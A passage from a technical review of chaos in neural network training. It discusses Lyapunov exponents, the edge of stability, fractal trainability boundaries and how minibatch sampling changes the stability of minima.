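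The average exponent becomes positive for learning rates between 1 and 10. At η = 10 it is about 0.68 per epoch, and in the plotted example the separation levels off after about 30 epochs. Growth at that rate for 30 epochs multiplies a distance by e^(0.68 × 30), or about 7 × 10⁸. The copies start out differing from the original by an average of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per weight, so they should end up differing by about 3.6 per weight. Two unrelated networks might be roughly that far apart, since the starting weights come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers are therefore consistent with exponential growth that continues until the copies are no more alike than unrelated networks.

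Jiménez-González and colleagues also count the percentage of starts that show clear exponential separation. It rises from zero at small learning rates to nearly 100% at a learning rate η of about 7.5. The network also needs the fewest epochs there, on average, to reach 90% accuracy on the test images. In their plotted example at η = 20, the network learns nothing useful. At η = 7.5 and 10, the sharpness settles close to 2/η once training has stabilised, so the network still reaches the edge of stability after the early chaos.

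They repeated the experiment with several changes:

- **Iris.** The 83-weight network again trained fastest around the learning rate where the exponent became positive.
- **Other activation functions.** The pattern held for sigmoid and ReLU units. With sigmoid units, training was about equally fast over a broad range of learning rates, and slowed down only above about 30.
- **Depth.** Two hidden layers of 32 units gave the same pattern, but even the fastest training took about 20 times as many epochs as with one layer of 64.
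- **Weight regularisation.** Penalties on large weights, with strengths of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, did not remove the match between fast training and positive exponents.
- **A convolutional network.** This type of network applies the same small filters across the whole image. Theirs had 9,098 weights, and its target was 80% accuracy on MNIST.
- **CIFAR-10.** A network with 789,258 weights showed the same pattern on these colour photographs, but the target was only 30% accuracy. Guessing gives 10%.

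These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is specific to tanh units or to one dataset. However, they all come from the same group and use full-batch training at a constant learning rate, and none of the networks is large by current standards.

The learning rates do not carry over to other networks. In preliminary runs on 5,000 MNIST images with sigmoid units, Danovski and colleagues saw exponential separation at learning rates from 0.1 to 5. At η = 1 it occurred even though the loss fell slowly and steadily, so a smooth loss curve does not rule out sensitivity. The learning rates in the later study were probably high partly because of its starting weights. Researchers usually divide the standard deviation of the starting weights by roughly the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for MNIST. Without that scaling, most tanh units start close to −1 or 1, where their gradients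 are tiny, so moving them takes a large learning rate.

### Fast training and the edge of chaos

Jiménez-González and colleagues suggest that their result may demonstrate Langton's hypothesis that computation works best at the transition to chaos. There are several reasons to doubt this.

The experiment optimises the time taken to reach a fixed accuracy, not the final test accuracy or the generalisation gap. The target is also easy, since a linear classifier with no hidden layer can reach about 92% on MNIST. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which learning rate produces the best network.

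Where training is fastest, nearly every start already has a positive exponent, so this point is also not at the edge of chaos. Jiménez-González and colleagues accurately describe the point of fastest training as the onset of fully developed sensitivity, which is the far end of the transition.

It is also unclear whether chaos makes training faster. A larger learning rate η takes longer steps, so we would expect the number of epochs needed to fall roughly as 1/η until overshooting outweighs the benefit. Training would then be fastest near the onset of instability even if chaos contributed nothing. If the number of epochs multiplied by η also has a minimum where the exponents turn positive, something beyond longer steps is speeding up training. A better test would change the exponent while keeping the learning rate fixed.

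Jiménez-González and colleagues favour the explanation that chaos adds exploration. In their account, gradient descent at small learning rates only improves on whatever solution is nearby, while sensitive dependence on initial conditions lets it search more widely. But a Lyapunov exponent compares two runs and doesn't measure how much of the space either one covers. In the double well, a run at η = 1.5 can be chaotic and still never leave the well it started in.

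They also propose finding a good learning rate by repeatedly halving the interval between a rate where ρ is near zero and one where it is near 100%. These runs could be short, because the separation shows up within a few dozen epochs. But 50 starts plus five copies of each would mean 300 short runs at every learning rate, and for networks this small it would usually be easier to time a few ordinary runs.

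### Reducing the weights to one number

In a June 2026 follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa ask whether the exponent can still be recovered after they compress all 50,890 weights into a single number per epoch. They record the weights at every epoch and compute the squared distance between every pair of epochs. They then place the epochs along a line so that the distances between them are preserved as well as possible, and use each epoch's position on the line as its single number.

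The summaries of neighbouring runs also separate exponentially, for about 30 epochs at η = 10. The resulting exponent depends on the learning rate in much the same way as the original.

If the distances are Euclidean, the procedure amounts to projecting the weights onto the direction in which they vary most during training. When two runs separate exponentially, almost any projection of the difference between them grows at the same rate, so the agreement is not very surprising. It is a good check that the result does not depend on adding up differences over all the weights, but it is not independent evidence of chaos, because the network, data and perturbation size are the same.

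In one example, the distance between the two runs' weights levels off after 24 epochs, and their test accuracies stop rising and falling together after about 20. Across the 50 starts, these two times have a correlation of 0.69, so the test accuracies roughly indicate when the distance between the weights levels off.

To compare where runs end up, the group also trained one network and 25 slightly perturbed copies at each learning rate. The final summaries stayed within a narrow range below about η = 7.5 and spread out widely above it. The group interprets the scattered endpoints as different local minima, but they could instead lie in a single connected valley, since the loss of such networks is flat in many directions.

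### Transient or lasting chaos

Every exponent above 0.05 in these studies was measured over a limited window, which usually ends when the copies are as far apart as they can get. At that point the measurement can no longer show whether the training map is still stretching small differences or the run has settled down and stopped stretching them.

If stretching at 0.68 per epoch stopped completely after 30 epochs and training continued to epoch 1,000, the exponent would be 0.68 over the first 30 epochs but only 0.02 over the whole run. Jiménez-González and colleagues therefore call the behaviour they observe a chaotic transient.

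A simple way to test whether the stretching has ended or the separation has only saturated would be to start with a smaller perturbation. At 0.68 per epoch, a perturbation 1,000 times smaller needs about 10 more epochs to reach the same size. If growth stops about 10 epochs later than before, the stretching was still going on when the original separation saturated, but if it stops at the same epoch, the stretching itself has ended. Danovski and colleagues varied the perturbation size on Iris and found that the exponent settled at 0.33 as the perturbation shrank. This is good evidence that the rate is not an artefact of the perturbation size, but it does not show when the stretching stops.

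A more direct solution is to keep rescaling the separation so that it never saturates. In *A Chaos Theory Approach to Understand Neural Network Optimization*, Sasdelli, Ajanthan and colleagues (2021) did this after every step, which let them follow the exponent throughout training. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with minibatches and found that small differences grew substantially within tens of steps, in several directions at once.

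They also derive a formula for the exponent, −ηh, where h is the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian. The derivation treats training as continuous and assumes that the Hessian changes slowly. With η = 0.1 and h = −5, the formula gives 0.5 per step, fairly close to the exact value of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. But it leaves out overshooting. A direction with ηh = 2.5 also stretches differences by a factor of 1.5 per step, whereas under the formula it would shrink them. This omission matters little in their experiments, where the sharpness stayed near 1/η, but it could matter a lot at the edge of stability. The rescaling method does not rely on the formula.

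Late in training, the exponent may be close to zero even at large learning rates. Farid found that it was at most about 0.01 per step in a small transformer at the edge of stability.

### Choices that change the number

Every ordinary measure of distance gives the same exponent in the limit of infinitely many steps, but different measures can give different exponents over 30 epochs. Relative to the Euclidean distance, the sum of absolute differences is larger when a separation is spread evenly over many weights than when it is concentrated in a few. A random perturbation starts out spread evenly but may end up concentrated in relatively few weights. For a network with 50,890 weights, this could make the exponents from the two measures differ by up to about 0.18 per epoch. The one-number summary suggests that the real difference is much smaller.

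Flat directions also make the edge of chaos hard to locate. Some pixels at the edges of MNIST images are blank in every training example, so the weights attached to them never change. We should therefore expect the long-run exponent to go from about zero to positive as the learning rate rises, rather than from negative to positive, and small positive exponents are difficult to tell from zero.

Researchers also have to choose where the exponential phase begins and ends. Including the levelling-off at the end makes the exponent too low, and starting too early can too, because the fastest-growing direction takes time to dominate. Danovski and colleagues used a program to pick the window with the best exponential fit. This method is reasonable, but it favours the stretches of training that look most chaotic.

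Jiménez-González and colleagues then discarded starts whose exponential fit had an R² of 0.9 or less (R² is the share of the variation that the fit explains) or whose exponent was below 0.05. They use the same thresholds to calculate ρ. At η = 1 the filter hardly matters, because about 90% of the starts passed and counting the rest as zero would lower the average exponent only from 0.33 to about 0.30. Near the onset of chaos, where few starts pass, it could make an average close to zero look clearly positive.

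The cut-off of 0.05 also excludes slow chaos from ρ. An exponent of 0.02 per epoch is below the cut-off but multiplies differences by more than 20,000 over 500 epochs. This affects small learning rates most, because each step moves the weights less. Where the loss curves downward, a curvature of −0.005 is enough to reach the cut-off at η = 10, but at η = 0.01 the curvature must be about −5. Part of the rise in ρ with the learning rate may therefore come from measuring per epoch.

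The size of the steps also seems to matter. On Iris, 4,000 epochs at η = 0.01 cover 40 units of training time, the same as 40 epochs at η = 1. If differences grew at an exponential rate of 0.33 per unit of time at both learning rates, they would grow by a factor of about 500,000 over those 4,000 epochs. But Danovski and colleagues saw no exponential growth at the smaller learning rate.

Another problem is that practical training often raises the learning rate at the start and lowers it later, so the training map changes from step to step. Farid points out that theorems about a fixed map then do not carry over unchanged. An exponent averaged over such a run does not correspond to any one learning rate, so researchers would have to report a separate exponent for each phase. Momentum also complicates the measurement because it carries part of each step into the next. Two runs with identical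 weights can still separate if their momentum differs. Sasdelli and colleagues therefore include the momentum in the system's state, doubling its size.

### The full spectrum and larger networks

The largest exponent does not show how many directions are unstable. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) answer this for a small network by computing the Jacobian of its final weights with respect to its initial weights. The Jacobian's singular values give the finite-time Lyapunov spectrum of the entire run.

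The network had 4,810 weights and learned to recognise small images of digits. After 25 epochs, when the training loss was near zero, training had amplified small differences in about 500 directions, some by orders of magnitude. The differences were almost unchanged in about 3,000 directions and had shrunk in about 750. So a run can converge even though it amplifies small differences in many directions.

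Belrose and Scherlis could perturb the starting weights by up to 1,000 units along one of the unchanged directions, and the same perturbation was still there at the end of training. Shifting the final weights along such directions barely changed predictions for the test digits, though it did change those for images of random noise. In the most strongly amplified direction, the Jacobian stopped predicting the outcome once the perturbation reached somewhere between 0.1 and 1. An exponent describes infinitesimal differences, and for their network that description stopped being accurate at roughly this size.

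The full calculation quickly becomes impractical. The Jacobian has about 23 million entries for this network and 2.6 billion for the main MNIST network of Jiménez-González and colleagues. Belrose and Scherlis could also compute the Jacobian one row at a time, but the memory required then grows with both the number of weights and the number of training steps.

Estimating only the largest exponent takes far fewer computing resources. Sasdelli and colleagues' method needs memory proportional to the number of weights, and about as much computation as training a second copy of the network. But each estimate covers only one starting point and one learning rate, and Danovski and colleagues' approach requires hundreds of training runs. Large models also do much of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, where rounding errors can be far larger than a perturbation of 10⁻⁸.

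Large models usually train with minibatches too, and at more ordinary learning rates. Chaos may also matter there. Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022) report in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* that removing the locally chaotic directions from such training makes it perform worse.

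## Does the exponent mark the limit of stable training?

The exponent marks the limit of stable training on a quadratic loss, but not in general. In neural networks, it can be positive at learning rates where training works well, and it can stay close to zero at learning rates just short of divergence. This is mainly because a network's sharpness changes during training until it roughly matches the learning rate.

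Jeremy Cohen and colleagues described this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent at a constant learning rate η. At first the loss fell at every step while the sharpness rose, a phase known as progressive sharpening. When the sharpness reached about 2/η, it hovered there. From then on the loss rose on some steps but still fell over longer stretches.

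A quadratic approximation of the loss cannot account for this, because it predicts divergence above 2/η.

### Why the sharpness stays near 2/η

Damian, Nichani and Lee proposed an explanation in *Self-Stabilization* (2022), which Farid condenses into two update rules. Let S be the sharpness and q the distance of the weights from the valley floor along the sharpest direction. Then, at each step,

q → (1 − ηS)q and S → S + η(α − βq²)

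where α is the rate at which the sharpness would rise without any oscillation, and β depends on how steeply the sharpness varies from place to place. Both are positive. The sharpness then goes through a cycle:

1. While S is below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1. Any oscillation shrinks, and the sharpness rises.
2. When S passes 2/η, the factor drops below −1. The weights now swing from one side of the valley to the other, further each time.
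3. Away from the valley floor, the gradient has an extra part proportional to q². This part does not reverse when the weights change sides, so its effect builds up, and it pushes the weights towards places where the sharpness is lower.
4. Once βq² exceeds α, the sharpness falls. When it is back below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and the sharpness starts to rise again.

The extra part of the gradient comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out.

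The double well lacks this feedback because the curvature at its minima is always 2, so a higher learning rate moves the run further along the route to chaos. In a network, the sharpness can instead settle at a lower value, which keeps ηS near 2.

The two rules also suggest that the exponent should be close to zero. Each step multiplies q by 1 − ηS, so if the oscillation neither dies out nor grows without limit, the logarithms of these factors' absolute values must average zero. If two runs have the same sharpness, a small difference in q between them is multiplied by the same factors. If their sharpness differs slightly too, linearising the rules around the balance point, where S = 2/η and q² = α/β, shows that differences grow by a factor of √(1 + 2η²α) per step. For a network whose sharpness would otherwise rise by 0.1% per step, the exponent is about 0.002, small enough that terms missing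 from the model could change its sign.

### A transformer at 56 learning rates

Farid tested this on a small transformer with one block, two attention heads and a width of 32. The task was to predict the next symbol in 64 short sequences generated by a random process with 12 symbols. Farid trained the model with full-batch gradient descent at 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4, using three random seeds that each set different data and starting weights.

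For each seed, training worked at 48 of the 56 learning rates. In these 144 runs, the final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times 2/η, with a median of 1.07, even though the learning rates spanned two orders of magnitude. None of the runs settled at a minimum. At the lowest learning rates, the loss alternated between slightly above and slightly below its downward trend. At higher rates, the fluctuations were larger and less regular. The table gives the correlation between fluctuations at consecutive steps, where −1 means perfect alternation.

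| Learning rate | Median correlation, range over the three seeds |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | −0.99 to −0.97 |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.95 to −0.92 |
| 0.3 to 1 | −0.74 to −0.68 |
| 1 and above | −0.66 to −0.32 |

Above these rates, training diverged. The sequence resembles the one in the double well, but Farid does not claim to have found the full series of period doublings. The loss was still drifting downwards, and 400 recorded steps per run were too few to identify cycles longer than two.

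Farid then continued 26 of the runs, at learning rates from 0.05 to 1.6, and measured the Hessian and the Lyapunov exponents directly. The sharpness was 5% to 14% above 2/η. At every step examined, between two and six eigenvalues exceeded this threshold. There may have been more, because Farid computed only the six largest.

The largest growth factor measured along the runs was between 0.9998 and 1.019 per two steps. It stayed close to 1 because the sharpest directions at consecutive steps were typically 86 degrees apart, so the stretching did not build up from one step to the next. If a single direction had stayed the sharpest throughout, a difference along it would have grown by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 every two steps.

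Farid describes these dynamics as neutral or weakly chaotic. Even at a factor of 1.019, a difference takes about 74 steps to double. Flat directions alone, without any chaos, would produce the lower end of the range, 0.9998.

The curvature along the direction of the steps, by contrast, averaged 2/η to within 0.2% in every run. An identity from Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, makes this match unsurprising. For ordinary gradient descent, the loss changes in one step by

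−η(1 − ηD/2)‖∇L‖²

where D is the average curvature between the old weights and the new ones. The loss therefore falls when D is below 2/η and rises when D is above it. If the loss goes up and down with little overall change, D must average about 2/η, whether or not nearby runs separate.

These measurements are the most direct evidence on this question, and they suggest that the exponent gives little warning as the learning rate nears the point where training fails. Two of the 26 runs had a learning rate of 1.6, and with one of their seeds, training failed at 1.68. In both runs, differences grew by no more than 1.9% every two steps. But the measurements come from a single small transformer trained on synthetic data, and Farid took them only late in training.

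### Strong chaos early, almost none later

Jiménez-González and colleagues found much larger exponents on MNIST, possibly because they measured them early in training. Their figure of 0.68 per step at a learning rate of 10 comes from roughly the first 30 steps, before the sharpness settled near 2/η. The self-stabilisation argument applies only after the sharpness settles. Before then, the average growth need not be close to zero, and a network can start in a region where the loss is far too sharp for the learning rate.

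In the catapult effect, which Lewkowycz and colleagues described in 2020, training starts out unstable but still converges. For example, the minima of a two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)² form a curved valley, whose sharpness u² + v² is lowest at u = v = 1. Farid starts the network near u = 1.6 and v = 0.4 with a learning rate η of 0.95. The sharpness there is about 2.7, well above the stability limit of 2/η = 2.11, so the weights bounce between the walls of the valley and the loss rises tenfold in two steps. The bouncing also carries the weights along the valley to a flatter part, where they converge to a minimum with a sharpness of 2.01.

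At the start of this run, each step multiplies a small difference across the valley by about −1.6, so an exponent measured over the first few steps could be strongly positive. But the long-run exponent is zero, as it is for any run that converges to this valley.

This explanation for the MNIST exponents is plausible but has not been tested directly. The two studies used different networks, learning rates and starting weights. Following a single full-batch run from the first step to the last with the rescaling method of Sasdelli and colleagues could settle the matter.

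Large language models also show sudden spikes in the loss during training. The developers of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, dealt with them by going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some of the data. Wortsman and colleagues later reproduced two instabilities in small models, one in which the scores inside the attention layers grow too large and another in which the model's output scores diverge. Farid lists as an open problem whether the spikes in large runs are catapults, other crossings of the stability limit, or escapes from one valley into another.

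### Is sharpness above 2/η enough for chaos?

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, write that exceeding 2/η is enough to make training chaotic. They attribute this result to Ly and Gong's *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes* (2025). If it were true, the edge of stability and the edge of chaos would be the same.

Ly and Gong conclude only that exceeding the threshold is sufficient for chaos along the sharpest direction "at single-iteration timescales". They add that the chaos lasts only if the growth rate averaged over time is positive.

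They measured this average on a synthetic landscape with two weights and varying roughness. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η over more than a tenfold range of learning rates. Across that range, the exponent had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.23. They describe the exponent as generally positive, but with a spread that wide, a sizeable minority of the values were probably negative.

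The two-value cycle of the double well at η = 1.1 casts doubt on the stronger claim, since its curvature averages slightly more than 2/η but its exponent is −0.86. A defender of the claim could object that the curvature exceeds 2/η only at every other step. With a single weight, a curvature above 2/η at every step would guarantee a positive exponent.

Adding a second weight removes this objection. Suppose the loss is V(x) + V(y), where V is the double well, and training starts at x = 1.116 and y = 0.815. At η = 1.1 the two weights swap values at every step, so one of them is always at the sharp point and the sharpness stays at 2.74, about 50% above 2/η = 1.82. But x and y do not affect each other, so small differences in either shrink at the same rate as before, and the exponent is still −0.86. Sharpness can therefore stay above 2/η without causing chaos.

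In this example, the sharpest direction alternates between x and y, so no perturbation stays in it for two steps in a row. In Farid's transformer, the sharpest directions at consecutive steps were also nearly perpendicular. Tuci and colleagues include the missing condition in their derivation, where the exponent becomes positive if the growth factors along the perturbation's path exceed 1 on average. The sharpness at each step only limits how much overshooting can stretch a perturbation.

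Nor does a sharpness below 2/η rule out chaos, because negative curvature also stretches differences.

### The boundary where training diverges

Whether or not the exponent locates the divergence boundary, there is not always a single learning rate at which training begins to fail. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein trained small networks at many combinations of two settings, such as separate learning rates for two layers, and mapped which combinations converged and which diverged. Zooming in on the border revealed ever finer structure, over more than ten orders of magnitude, for every type of network in the study, including deep linear ones.

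In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), Torkamandi reported a similar border for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most language models, when the attention layers and the fully connected layers had separate learning rates.

Farid's transformer showed hints of the same pattern. For two of the seeds, training alternated between success and failure across learning rates from 1.5 to 2.5. With one of them, training failed at 1.68 but worked at 2.47. For the third seed, every learning rate up to about 1.85 worked in the main experiment, but one of the follow-up runs diverged at 1.6. The 56 learning rates tested are too few to tell whether the boundary is fractal.

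A fractal boundary requires very little. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, added a ripple to a parabola:

f(x) = x² + ε cos(2πx/ℓ)

Here ε is the height of the ripple and ℓ its wavelength. Liu ran 1,000 steps of gradient descent from x = 1, with ε = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1, at learning rates between 0 and 1.5 on grids of up to 2³² intervals. As the grid became finer, the number of switches between bounded and divergent runs grew almost in proportion to the number of grid points. This gave the boundary an estimated dimension of 0.996, compared with 0 for a single sharp threshold and 1 for a solid range of learning rates.

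The dimension depended only on the ratio ε/ℓ², which measures how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. The fractal structure appeared when this ratio passed about 1/(2π²), or 0.05. This is exactly where the loss stops being convex (curving upwards everywhere).

Liu's explanation connects the boundary to chaos. A small change in the learning rate moves the weights to a slightly different place, where the gradient may be very different, and later steps amplify the difference. If this happens before it is settled whether the run will diverge, training can diverge at one learning rate and not at a neighbouring one. The amplification only has to last for a limited time, so transient chaos is enough.

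In the same example, training can be chaotic at learning rates well below those at which it diverges. The ripple changes each step by a limited amount, so no run diverges at a learning rate below 1, the limit for the parabola alone. But the ripples are so closely spaced that the sharpest minima become unstable at about 0.0025, roughly 400 times lower. At a learning rate of 0.4, a rough calculation gives an exponent of about 5 per step, yet the run stays bounded.

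The run would not be useful, however, because its loss would average about 13, compared with 1.2 at the start. Liu counts a run as trainable unless its losses add up to more than 10¹⁶, so this boundary separates bounded runs from unbounded ones, and many of the bounded runs learn nothing. How much chaos harms a run before it diverges depends on the landscape. In Kong and Tao's simulations, the ripples were much smaller, and the loss stayed low despite an even larger exponent.

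The fractal boundary matters less for choosing a learning rate than it might seem. In Farid's main experiment, all three seeds trained successfully at every learning rate below 1.5, so a somewhat lower rate would avoid the unpredictable region.

### Language models and other optimisers

Language models train on minibatches, usually with AdamW, which scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients and steadily shrinks the weights. The threshold for full-batch gradient descent does not apply directly, because minibatch noise and the scaling both shift it.

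Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, therefore estimated the limit by simulation. They took a checkpoint from training, replaced the loss on each minibatch with its quadratic approximation, and continued training at a range of learning rates. They defined the critical learning rate as the lowest one at which the simulated weights diverged. They counted the model as being at the edge of stability if the learning rate actually used was close to this critical rate.

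Before doing this, Cai and colleagues had to deal with negative curvature. In a quadratic approximation, the weights diverge along any direction of negative curvature at every positive learning rate, so the approximation would have predicted instability even though real training remained stable. They found such directions throughout their language-model runs, although after the initial warm-up the most negative curvature was at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature. They cancelled it by adding a little positive curvature in every direction.

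They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. Training was often at the edge of stability, but there were clear exceptions:

- **Small batches.** At batch sizes of 512 and 1,024, the models were at the edge for much of training. With sufficiently small batches, the simulations after the early phase stayed bounded at every learning rate tested.
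- **Falling learning rates.** Lowering the learning rate late in training can take the model away from the edge. After a moderate drop, the critical rate sometimes fell until the model was back at the edge. After a large drop, the model stayed in the stable region for the rest of the run.
- **Very high learning rates.** At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average only about a tenth of the rate in use. The final loss was higher than at more moderate rates, but the models could still operate far beyond the estimated limit.

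This is good evidence that the edge of stability also occurs in language-model training, at least in models much smaller than today's largest. It is weaker evidence about chaos, because the simulation fixes the curvature of each minibatch's loss at its checkpoint value, whereas a Lyapunov exponent depends on how the curvature changes along the run. A model can be at the edge of stability while real runs separate slowly or not at all, as in Farid's transformer.

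The threshold also depends on the optimiser's measure of step length. Ordinary gradient descent uses Euclidean distance. Sign descent uses the largest change to any single weight, and spectral descent, which underlies the optimiser Muon, uses the largest singular value of the change to a weight matrix. Islamov and colleagues define a generalised sharpness for these methods as the greatest curvature along any step of length one under the optimiser's measure.

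During full-batch training of small networks, including transformers, the generalised sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there or slightly above. With spectral descent on CIFAR-10, the ordinary sharpness remained far below 2/η, so anyone tracking only that measure would have thought training was well inside the stable region.

Islamov and colleagues prove that, on a quadratic loss, these methods always converge when the generalised sharpness is below 2/η. Above 2/η, they prove divergence only from special starting points, whereas ordinary gradient descent diverges from almost all starting points. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) shows that different directions can have different stability thresholds, so at the same learning rate some starting points can lead to convergence and others to divergence. Even on these simple losses, there may therefore be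 no single limit for an exponent to mark.

The limit for Muon itself is still unknown. Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* that Muon ran stably on CIFAR-10 above the threshold that applies to Adam and similar optimisers. That threshold may be the wrong one for Muon, since Islamov and colleagues found that the generalised sharpness settled near 2/η under spectral descent. But they tested spectral descent without minibatches or momentum, which training with Muon normally includes.

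## How does random sampling of the training data change the exponent?

Random sampling can stabilise a minimum that full-batch gradient descent would leave, or destabilise one where it would stay. In full-batch descent, the growth factor at each step depends on the curvature averaged over all the training examples. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), it depends on the curvature of a random minibatch, so it varies from step to step, and the exponent is the average of its logarithm.

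### A different map at every step

Each minibatch has its own loss and therefore its own training map. At every step, SGD draws a minibatch at random and applies the corresponding map. Mathematicians call this kind of process a random dynamical system. After n steps, a small difference v₀ between two runs becomes

vₙ = (I − ηHₙ) ⋯ (I − ηH₂)(I − ηH₁)v₀

where Hₖ is the Hessian of the kth minibatch's loss at the weights the run has reached. The exponent is still the long-run average of the logarithm of the growth. At a minimum that fits every training example, almost every sequence of draws gives the same value.

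Both copies of the network have to see the same minibatches in the same order, because otherwise the distance between them also contains sampling noise. A toy problem from Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, shows the difference. A single weight x is fitted to two data points, 1 and −1, one at a time, so each step is x → (1 − η)x ± η with a random sign. At η = 0.5 the weight never settles, and its typical distance from zero is about 0.58. But two copies that see the same draws receive the same kicks, so the difference between them halves at every step and the exponent is ln 0.5, about −0.69. With separate draws they would stay roughly 0.8 apart forever. A run can therefore jump around indefinitely without being chaotic. (The path that the copies converge to depends on the draws and not on the start, which makes it a very simple random attractor.)

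### An example where sampling stabilises training

Suppose we train a single weight x on two equally likely examples with a learning rate of 1. Both examples' losses have their minimum at x = 0, and their curvatures are 0.9 and 3.3.

Full-batch descent uses the average curvature, 2.1. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 2.1 = −1.1, so the exponent is ln 1.1 ≈ 0.10 and x moves away from the minimum.

SGD multiplies x by 0.1 when it draws the first example and by −2.3 when it draws the second. Its exponent is

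½(ln 0.1 + ln 2.3) ≈ −0.73

The steep example more than doubles the distance to the minimum, but the other cuts it to a tenth. Over a long run, SGD samples the two about equally often, so a typical pair of steps multiplies the distance by 0.23. In this linear model, SGD converges almost surely (with probability 1).

The full-batch factor, −1.1, is the average of 0.1 and −2.3. The exponent for full-batch descent is therefore the logarithm of the average factor, while the exponent for SGD is the average of the logarithms. A factor close to zero makes SGD's exponent much lower.

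Sampling can also destabilise a minimum. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) describes a one-weight loss, averaged over two training examples, with two minima of the same average curvature. At one minimum both examples have curvature 2, and at the other they have curvatures 0.2 and 3.8. (The paper prints half these values, but with those SGD would be stable at both minima.) At a learning rate of 0.7, each full-batch step multiplies the displacement from either minimum by −0.4, so descent converges. At the uneven minimum, an SGD step multiplies it by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on the example sampled, which gives an exponent of about +0.18. In the paper's simulations, SGD always left that minimum and settled at the other.

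### Almost-sure and mean-square stability

In the example with curvatures 0.9 and 3.3, the average squared distance to the minimum grows even though almost every run converges. Each step multiplies the squared distance by either 0.01 or 5.29, so it multiplies the average squared distance by the mean of these factors, 2.65.

After 20 steps, a typical run's distance from the minimum is less than a millionth of its original value, while the mean squared distance across runs is about 290 million times its original value. About 96% of that mean comes from runs that drew the steep example all 20 times, which happens once in a million runs.

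A minimum is almost surely stable if the exponent is negative, and mean-square stable if the average squared distance from it stays bounded. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, for a single direction, SGD converges in probability exactly when the average of ln|1 − ηh| is negative, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature sampled at each step. Mean-square stability is stricter because rare outliers can dominate an average of squares.

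Most earlier work used the mean-square definition, which Wu and his co-authors introduced. For one direction with average curvature a, and with s as the standard deviation of the curvature across examples, their condition for single-example steps is

(1 − ηa)² + η²s² ≤ 1

The quantity s is called the non-uniformity. In our example a = 2.1 and s = 1.2, so the left side is 1.21 + 1.44 = 2.65. For both pairs of curvatures, the table shows the learning rates that each definition allows.

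| | Curvatures 0.9 and 3.3 | Curvatures 0.2 and 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, mean-square stable | below 0.72 | below 0.55 |
| Full-batch descent, stable | below 0.95 | below 1 |
| SGD, negative exponent | below 1.41 | below 0.56, and from 4.70 to 5.26 |

*Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2023) derives the exact step-size limit for mean-square stability, for any number of weights, and proves that smaller batches never raise it. SGD with batch size B has the same limit as a process that usually takes full-batch steps but takes a single-example step with probability roughly 1/B. A moderate batch therefore brings the limit close to that of full-batch descent, unless the examples' curvatures differ a lot.

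The second range in the bottom right cell shows why a negative exponent does not guarantee that a real network will converge. At a learning rate of 4.8, one example multiplies the distance by 0.04 and the other by about −17. The run converges in the linear model, but along the way the distance grows so much that a real network could easily leave the region where that model applies. Mean-square stability, by contrast, is too strict, because it rules out a minimum on the basis of runs that almost never happen.

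### The theorem of Chemnitz and Engel

Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, prove that the sign of the exponent determines which minima SGD can reach in a nonlinear network. Their network has a single numerical output and more weights than training examples. It can usually fit all N examples exactly, and with D weights the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension D − N. Every point on this surface is a global minimum with zero loss. It is also a fixed point of SGD whichever examples are sampled, because each example's gradient is zero there.

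At such a minimum, let gᵢ be the gradient of the network's output on example i with respect to the weights. For squared error, the Hessian of that example's loss is gᵢgᵢᵀ. A step on example i multiplies a small difference along gᵢ by 1 − η‖gᵢ‖² and leaves any difference perpendicular to gᵢ unchanged.

Directions along the surface are perpendicular to all the gᵢ, so no step changes a difference along them, and their exponent is zero. Moving along the surface only takes the weights from one perfect fit to another, so the minimum's stability depends on whether a run pushed off the surface returns to it. Including the zero exponents would hide this, so Chemnitz and Engel define their exponent λ using only the N directions across the surface, which the gᵢ span.

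The theorem has three general assumptions:

1. The gradients g₁, …, g_N are linearly independent at every global minimum, which holds for almost all training data.
2. The random starting weights have a distribution, such as a normal one, that gives probability zero to exactly the sets of zero volume.
3. No training map squeezes a region with positive volume into a set of zero volume.

The minimum must also be regular, which means that no example has η‖gᵢ‖² equal to 1 or 2, and that the examples cannot be split into two groups with every gradient in one group perpendicular to every gradient in the other. Almost every choice of gradients satisfies both conditions.

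For SGD with one example per step, the result is then:

- If λ < 0, SGD has a positive probability of converging to a point in any neighbourhood of the minimum on the surface, however small.
- If λ > 0, the minimum has a neighbourhood on the surface in which SGD converges with probability zero.

The theorem leaves the case λ = 0 open. The same paper proves the corresponding result for full-batch descent, where the exponent is negative exactly when the sharpness is below 2/η.

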